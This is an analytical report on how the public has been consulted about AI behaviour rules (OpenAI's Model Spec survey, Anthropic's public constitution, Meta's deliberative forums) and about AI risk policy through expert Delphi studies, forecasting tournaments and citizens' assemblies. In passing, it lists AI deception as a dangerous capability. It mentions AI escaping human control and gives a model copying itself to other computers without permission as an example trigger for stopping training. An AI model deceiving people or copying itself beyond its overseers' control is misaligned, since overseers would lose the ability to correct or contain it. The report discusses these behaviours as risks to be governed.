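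Many of the committee's objections were about the conditions of the research, such as repeated lumbar punctures, long scans, or frequent visits without clear payment for travel. These problems can make volunteers drop out, and a scientist judging whether an experiment will answer its question could easily miss them. The committee only advises. The charity's staff weigh its views along with the scientists' comments, the budget and the charity's priorities, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

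In Australia, the Cancer Council New South Wales gives lay reviewers more power. *From inclusion to independence* describes how trained lay people rank proposals by their own criteria. An oversight committee then gives their ranking the same weight as the scientists'. If the two rankings differ sharply, a group that includes both lay reviewers and scientists discusses the difference openly. Because lay reviewers have half the weight, scoring a proposal half a point better than the scientists would move the average by 0.25, about four times as much as the survivors on the Defense Department's panels could.

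## Public input into the written rules for AI behavior

AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave, but, unlike Cancer Council New South Wales, they have kept the whole decision for themselves. OpenAI ran a survey, Anthropic collected votes on short statements, and Meta commissioned deliberative polls.

All three exercises were about rules that a developer can write into a behavior specification, the document where it describes how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

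### Two kinds of rule

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it. It also publishes the document so that outsiders can tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a deliberate choice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule has a level of authority, which settles conflicts between instructions. Hard rules apply to everyone, and most of them ban behavior that could contribute to catastrophes, physical harm or crime. Defaults apply unless a user, or a business building on the model, asks for something else. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of him, but he cannot override the hard rule against helping him make a bomb.

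This system sorts rules by who can override them. When deciding whom to consult, it is more useful to sort them by whether they depend mainly on values or on technical risk. Many rules about tone, political topics and personal autonomy depend mainly on values. For example, OpenAI wants its models to help write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification, and no experiment could show whether that is right. Other rules depend on technical risk, such as how much a particular answer would help someone build a weapon, which a survey of the public would not establish.

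Many disputed rules involve both.

| Request to the model | Question of values | Technical question |
|---|---|---|
| Insult me for fun | Should people get rudeness if they ask for it? | Hardly any |
| Write erotica for an adult | Is this acceptable content? | Can the system tell adults from children? |
| Write a political message for one kind of voter | How much targeted persuasion is acceptable? | Would it work on a mass scale? |
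| Explain how to make a bomb | Hardly any dispute | How much would the answer help? |

OpenAI gives a good reason to consult the public about a model's values. It argues that even an advanced model needs more than a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. The same applies to OpenAI's employees. They know more than the public about what a model can do, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether it should lecture someone starting a tobacco business.

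### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

In August 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had picked the prompts because people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, it took one answer from its GPT-4o model and generated three others to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored some ready-made grading criteria and wrote their own.

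The participants met no experts and did not discuss the prompts with each other, so this was a survey rather than mixed deliberation. It can show what people preferred on first reading, but not what they would have thought after hearing objections.

To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

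The 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If agreement means putting two of the four answers in the same order, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 percent, the figure would be little evidence about the document.

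### From disagreements to proposals

OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher could not read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

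OpenAI did not go back to the participants with the proposed rules under either method, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. This is a serious gap, because a rule covers far more cases than the example that inspired it. Someone who prefers a frank answer to one question about a politician may not want frank answers about all politicians.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It separated clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec already intended but expressed poorly, from changes of principle. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority.

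LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes the main results:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic.
- **Rejected:** more freedom to write political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted. OpenAI was worried about individualized political targeting on a large scale.
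- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported. OpenAI wanted more research and product work first.

So OpenAI adopted the public's view where it matched what the company already intended. The other two decisions may still have been right. A person comparing four answers to one prompt sees one political message, not the millions a campaign could send, and OpenAI says its survey was not designed to capture such wider effects. Participants also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

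However, OpenAI overruled the participants partly because of these risks, which it had never told them about, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their view. In a deliberative poll, an expert on political manipulation could have made the case for restrictions and another expert could have replied. If participants had then accepted the restriction, OpenAI would have had public support for it, and if not, its disagreement with the public would have been much clearer.

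OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. Since the August survey, it seems to have relied on less structured input. In March 2026 it wrote that it was investing in collective alignment and had made many changes in response to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but it did not announce a second survey. Members of the public have no vote on the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from research, product, legal and other departments approves the final text.

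### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic took a more direct approach by working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let the public write principles and then training a model on them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the experiment the following year in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on whether they agree with short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers looked for statements that were popular in every group. They removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and rewrote the rest as principles that a model could use. Participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them or question experts.

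About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's employees had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior instead of listing behavior to avoid.

Requiring agreement across groups protected minorities from being outvoted, but it left the hardest questions unanswered. For example, participants split over whether a model should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither answer became a principle. A developer still has to decide what the model does when the common good and individual liberty conflict.

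Anthropic used constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from its own judgments about which answers follow them better. One model was trained on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and race. It also more often reframed questions on contentious topics positively, where a model might otherwise refuse to answer.

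This is stronger evidence of an effect than OpenAI has published, because the experiment traced public input through to a model's behavior. But it compared two whole documents, which differed in length, wording and emphasis as well as in who had written them. A team of employees told to write more about impartiality might have produced the same drop in bias.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 and mentioned feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public survey or vote. The company has shown that the public can supply principles for training a model, but it did not make this its usual practice.

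### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums most closely resemble the older exercises on nanotechnology and nuclear power. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about AI chatbots, such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations or seem human. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the event as four deliberative polls, one per country, run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab with Meta and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team.

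Participants received briefing material, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members and intervened if people were uncivil. Each group then agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Meta said the experts were meant to clear up contested points, raise new trade-offs and correct misinformation.

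The table gives the percentage in favor before and after.

| Statement or proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Chatbots use past conversations even if the user is not told | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They do so if the user is told | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| They do so if the user is told and can delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
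| Chatbots are as humanlike as possible if the user is told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Chatbots offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |

Participants mostly became more willing to accept chatbots under certain conditions, especially that users know what is happening and can control it. Lay panels at the consensus conferences on genetically modified crops also gave conditional approval.

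Part of the shift in opinion came from people who had been undecided. In Germany, the share who wanted informational chatbots to be predictable rather than "edgy" rose by 11.8 percentage points, while the share answering "don't know" fell by 11.4 points. The share who disagreed hardly changed. The American nanotechnology forum had the same pattern.

Unlike that forum, Meta's had a control group. The polling company YouGov found 5,476 people who were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and set aside the rest as the control group, 1,108 of whom answered the questionnaire twice. Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. In the United States, for example, participants' average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group's fell by about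 0.37. That leaves about 0.6 points that can count as an effect of the forum.

Across the four countries, 30 of these differences were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. With 36 ratings compared in each country, chance alone should produce about seven in total. The forum therefore changed opinions, but on most proposals, if participants moved more than people who had stayed at home, the difference was too small to detect.

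Even the significant differences need some caution. Only 39 percent of the people invited took part, so the comparison is between people who gave up a weekend and a control group that includes many who would not have. In Germany the two groups already differed on 13 of the 36 ratings before the forum began. The control group also received no briefing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the discussion or the experts from that of reading the briefing. Participants may also have learned from using chatbots, since the share who had ever used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country between the two questionnaires.

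The answers also depended heavily on wording. By the end, 78 percent of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, but 64 percent thought users should be able to interact with them "in any way they desire within legal bounds". At least 42 percent must have supported both positions, and a company could cite either figure as the public's wish.

### What Meta did with the results

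Meta's published summary, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), is more flattering than the data support. Broxmeyer wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That figure seems to come from the knowledge test, where it was the largest gain and showed that more people could define "hallucinate" (when a chatbot makes things up), not that their perspectives had changed. Broxmeyer also reported that deliberation increased agreement with using past conversations as long as people are informed. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. It rose in all four countries only when users could also delete their history.

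Meta's product teams decide what to do with a forum's results. According to Meta's page *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, the forum guided notifications that tell users about AI activity, informed the company's approach to chatbot memory and helped a design team choose a more neutral default personality. The page does not mention romance, although about three quarters of participants in every country wanted chatbots to avoid it.

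These effects are plausible, but the only evidence for them is Meta's own account, and Meta does not say what it would otherwise have done. The memory case is especially weak evidence for the value of deliberation. Between 67 and 78 percent of participants already accepted memory with disclosure before the forum, so Meta would have gotten the same advice from an ordinary survey. The company also had a commercial reason to want chatbots that remember their users, and a decision against its commercial interest would be more convincing evidence.

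Later forums have covered AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in October 2024, with a control group of 1,033. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, again with transparency and user control, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region to standardized ones. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls these findings helpful but names no product that changed because of them.

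### Who decides, and for whom

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratic processes are most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and they see the Meta forums and the Anthropic experiment as promising first steps. Choosing a popular chatbot's default behavior is such a decision, since most users will never change it. The few hundred people who could write that default are unlikely to share the habits and politics of everyone it affects. Supporters of public input do not claim that ordinary people know more about AI than its developers.

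The obvious objection is that the companies control the process. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers, built the ranker, drafted the proposals and approved the final text. Meta chose the countries, although Stanford's involvement and the public report made its forum easier to check. Companies can also benefit from looking democratic. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that large technology companies funded much of the research on using language models to improve democratic decisions, and that such demonstrations can help answer the charge that AI undermines democracy.

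Company control makes the public's influence hard to prove, though it does not make the results worthless. OpenAI can show influence more easily than the British research council could with nanomedicine, because it publishes successive versions of the Model Spec and anyone can compare the wording before and after a consultation. It could also commit in advance to adopt any change to a default that passes a set level of support, unless it publishes a specific reason not to. That would leave the hard rules to the company but make it harder to ignore the public on matters of taste and values.

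Unrepresentative samples are a more ordinary problem. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, which excludes most people in many of the countries where they lived. Chang and colleagues describe Meta's results as generalizable to each country's population because they weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, but not for drawing everyone from YouGov's panel of volunteers, or for the lack of interest in joining the forum among two thirds of those interviewed. People who dislike chatbots, or have no time for a weekend of video calls, may be missing from every age group.

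Even a larger and fairer sample would not help answer questions of fact. Meta's questionnaire included several predictions about chatbots. Before the forum, majorities in all four countries agreed that chatbots would cause students to lose the ability to think critically, and smaller majorities still agreed afterwards. In Spain, the share who expected chatbots to make people less lonely rose from 44 to 54 percent over a weekend. Neither result is evidence of how chatbots affect students or loneliness. A developer writing a rule on companionship would still need a study of whether chatbots reduce loneliness, even though most Spanish participants expected them to.

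The public can say what safeguards it wants even when the facts are uncertain. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters but more open to it with protections, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Lay people can reasonably set that condition, but the companies would have to test whether users read what they approve or click "yes" out of habit.

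## Expert and public judgment in AI safety policy

Most people can say from experience whether a chatbot should seem human. AI safety policy deals with harder questions, such as which dangers governments should tackle first, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how fast companies may build more capable systems. Researchers have mostly put these questions to experts alone. Several groups now want randomly selected citizens to help answer them, but there is little evidence on whether this would change anyone's judgment.

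### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare 24 risks. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

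Participants did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies would take "pragmatic" measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
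| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means very little, since the scores differ by only 0.05 points. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so two risks may have different scores because different specialists rated them. When all 272 could pick their three greatest worries from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. The categories also overlap. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, describes competition as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

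Participants' overall level of concern is clearer than their ranking of the risks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are introduced. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

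A Delphi study could show how much experts change their judgments after reading each other's reasons, but Saeri and colleagues compare the two scenarios, not the three rounds. Experts' average severity ratings were 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with safeguards than without. This difference measures how much the experts expected safeguards to help, not how much they changed their minds. The survey also filled in each participant's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to calculate the changes between rounds.

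### Who was missing

The experts judged that AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but nobody took part as a member of the public. Of the 211 participants whose region is known, 167 were from North America or Europe and only five were from Africa or Latin America. Only nine said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI, although employees of these companies know the most about unreleased systems.

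A lay panel might have ranked the risks differently, as lay people did with food hazards. It might also have improved the severity scale, which contained value judgments. The scale put a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, which, taken literally, values a death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across different kinds of harm. They had tested the scale on six experts, who thought the original $10 billion financial threshold was too low. Knowing how AI works does not help anyone decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy, so lay participants could reasonably have helped write the scale, even if experts then supplied all the probabilities.

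The choice of categories affected the experts' ratings too. One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but the scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several participants said their low ratings reflected confusion about this. The researchers left the risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant.

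### Before and after a talk at Harvard

An event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026 recorded how likely participants thought a harm was, which most of the older exercises did not do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience had 13 minutes for questions.

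*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' answers to an anonymous poll taken before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of roughly 180 attendees whose two answers were matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of these 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

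| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The downward movement among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The pattern in the other groups is stronger evidence that newcomers moved more than people who already knew the argument. But the organizers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they had known little before.

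This audience was far from typical. Its initial median estimate was around 50 percent, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The Harvard question's assumption that nobody would restrain the companies may explain part of the difference. Another part is surely due to who attended, since people who think AI is harmless seldom go to a talk based on a book with that title.

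There was also no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they felt it was expected of them. Participants became more confident, especially those who had raised their estimates, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that they had really changed their beliefs. That may be so, but Soares was judging the effect of his own talk, and a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not he is right.

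The poll shows that a single event can change lay people's risk estimates, at least for an evening. It provides no evidence that the new estimates were more accurate. To find out how much depended on the speaker, organizers could randomly assign people to hear either Soares alone or Soares with an equally prominent skeptic, then poll both groups again months later.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

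From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes superforecasters as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts on 172 questions, debated them and had incentives to share their best arguments.

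According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would soon find out whose long-term forecasts were right. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were.

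People who start with different assumptions about how quickly the world can change may weigh the same arguments honestly and still disagree widely about AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to try to find the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the skeptics' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when the harm might come, though this question also covered more kinds of harm than extinction.

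By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions against events. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists at 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

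Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with a forecaster's views on long-term risks, so neither camp's record proves that it is right about extinction. The next large set of questions can't be checked until 2030. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 AI experts who make new forecasts roughly every month.

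### Why superforecasters are not a lay panel

Most superforecasters had no professional expertise in AI, but they were not ordinary lay participants, because the institute had chosen them for their rare skill at putting accurate numbers on uncertain events. The institute also collected forecasts from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the distance between the 3rd and 50th percentiles.

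The tournament also covered only probabilities. Its organizers did not choose the superforecasters to represent the public's values or ask them what risks would be acceptable for which benefits. The superforecasters' failure to persuade the specialists is therefore weak evidence of whether ordinary citizens could change experts' priorities, as patients did in Quebec.

The public's low scores are a good reason not to ask an assembly for the probability of extinction. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy in the tournament by about one standard deviation. But combining answers mainly removes errors that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone on a panel has heard the same vivid story or the same reassuring expert, they will err in the same direction, and taking the median won't remove that error.

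### Panels that have already met

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI for its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel agreed on nine key messages, which the presidency published in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them and called for investment in teaching people to deal with AI. It considered AI's opportunities for scientific research unprecedented but saw deepfakes and unreliable information as a serious risk to people and democracy. It also discussed AI's ecological footprint and the power relations in the economy.

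The Delphi experts shared several of these concerns. They put false information and concentrated power in their top five, and environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks they thought would still have a catastrophe probability above 10 percent with safeguards. The overlap is a little surprising, since the Belgian panel considered AI in general and the experts considered its dangers. But a list of agreed messages, like a consensus conference's report, cannot show whether the panel changed anyone's mind.

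The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished on November 22, 2026. Recruiters had gone door to door across the EU in May and June, according to *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy*, a page by Mehr Demokratie, a German association for direct democracy. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met in Brussels in September, online in October and in Brussels again in November.

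The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience made 23 recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among the main topics of discussion, but the recommendations were about strengthening democracy. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) describes four groups of proposals. In the group closest to AI, on technology and information, the panel asked for reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. The other three groups dealt with citizen participation, accountable institutions and social cohesion.

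The panel's proposals are useful evidence of what Europeans want from their information systems, but the panel did not judge whether advanced AI might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The Commission says the proposals will inform its work on democratic resilience, which leaves it free to decide how much weight to give them.

No national or global assembly seems to have recorded its members' judgments of catastrophic AI risk before and after deliberating. Meta's forums were about how chatbots and AI agents should behave. Any prediction of what an assembly would conclude about the pace of AI development is therefore an extrapolation.

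### Proposals for citizens' assemblies

Popular demand for AI regulation has grown quickly, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. His remark introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, about alternative ways for communities to bring about change.

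Tang also co-wrote the most ambitious proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), with the political scientist Hélène Landemore. The paper argues that a citizens' assembly, representing humanity's diversity and independent of AI companies and national governments, could help slow the development of the most powerful systems. Earlier that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a more careful pace, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. But no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the United States or China.

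Landemore and Tang compare AI companies' choice between slowing down and racing to a stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating, but only if everyone else cooperates too. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both slow down. A company that races gains 4 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. A company should then slow down if the chance that its rival will do so is above 40 percent, because its expected gain is then more than the 4 it would get from racing. The companies therefore need assurance that the other will slow down more than they need a world authority to force them.

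Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do the verification. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the danger thresholds themselves, a rival has little reason to trust the result.

The argument depends on what the companies and governments want. If the payoff for racing while the other side waits were 12 instead of 4, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no witness could help. That would be a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is one, because a temporary lead is worth little if it might ruin the leader too. A government that thinks the danger is small, or the military advantage enormous, could disagree.

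Unlike most earlier panels, the assembly would also be meant to make a slowdown credible, whether or not it changed anyone's estimate of the danger. The Cambridge board of 1976 is an encouraging precedent, because its main contribution seems to have been its authority with politicians. But the board had to convince only nine councillors in one city, while a global assembly would need the trust of the American and Chinese governments, and either might suspect that the other had pressured its own citizens in the assembly.

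A coalition of research and civic organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, runs the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for local community assemblies and global deliberation to contribute to international AI governance. In July 2026, the coalition launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September, it began workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It is still working out how to hold these discussions, so it has no results on AI risk to report.

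### Secrecy and speed

Some of the most important facts about AI risk are secret. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help design a dangerous virus can't explain the method to a room of strangers, and companies guard the details of their training. Landemore and Tang answer that evaluators would inspect the companies on everyone's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's.

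An assembly could probably do useful work with summaries. Its members do not need to know how to make a virus to decide what chance of an AI system helping someone make one is too high. But where experts' estimates are very uncertain, as they often are for AI, the assembly would have to judge the likelihood for itself, as participants in the American homeland security workshops did. It would also depend completely on the evaluators, so it should at least have a say in who they are and what they test.

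Speed is a more serious problem. The European panel took six months from the start of recruitment to its recommendations. Expert studies are slow too. Saeri and colleagues published their results about nine months after the first round. A briefing book written at the start of such a process could be out of date by the end, especially since AI progress has badly surprised even superforecasters.

Organizers could partly keep an assembly's conclusions from going out of date by asking about rules instead of particular models. An assembly might decide, for example, that a company must stop training if a model can copy itself to other computers without permission, and that condition would still make sense for next year's models. Landemore and Tang would add that they want to change the pace of development itself. This is a fair reply but somewhat circular, because the assembly needs time to meet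 before it can help slow development.

### Disagreement among experts

The tournament suggests that more discussion will not produce an agreed expert estimate for an assembly to use, but some decisions may not need one. In a population of about 8 billion, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to some 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent chance to 240 million. Either figure could justify expensive precautions if they would reduce the risk, so a panel could support them without choosing between the estimates. It would still have trouble judging how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for the precautions.

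Lay participants also have reasonable ways to judge experts who disagree, such as looking at who admits uncertainty and who stands to gain. In the Harvard poll, newcomers changed their views the most. An assembly would consist mainly of newcomers, so its result may depend heavily on the choice of speakers. Organizers should let opposing sides each present their own case and answer the other's, as was done in South Korea, and vary the order of speakers between groups. They should also record members' views before anyone speaks. Otherwise, a critic could attribute the result to the speakers, and nobody could disprove it.

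### Decisions inside companies

A national assembly normally advises a government, but companies decide when to train a model, which tests to run and when to release it. The Delphi experts gave both developers and governments primary responsibility for dealing with most risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken the efforts of both, by putting careful companies at a disadvantage and giving them a reason to lobby for looser rules.

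Landemore and Tang answer that companies would slow down willingly if they trusted their rivals to do the same. The September pledges give this some support, though a pledge is easy to keep until it means losing customers. Community assemblies of the kind the Citizens' Track supports avoid part of the problem, because a town or a school can decide for itself whether to use an AI system. These decisions matter to the people affected but have little effect on how powerful the next model is.

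In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose giving citizens a more direct say over the data companies need. Internet users now consent to data collection by clicking on notices that few of them read, and nobody can practically ask everyone whose writing or photographs might help train a model. A "consent assembly" of randomly selected people would hear from the company and its critics, then decide on everyone's behalf whether to consent, refuse or set conditions.

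Giving the assembly a specific yes-or-no request would make it much easier to tell whether it had changed anything. It would also raise the question of why a few dozen strangers should be able to consent for someone who objects. Kyi and colleagues reply that individual consent does not really protect people either, because data about one person often reveals something about others. The idea is still only a proposal, and companies would have little reason to accept a refusal unless a law required them to.
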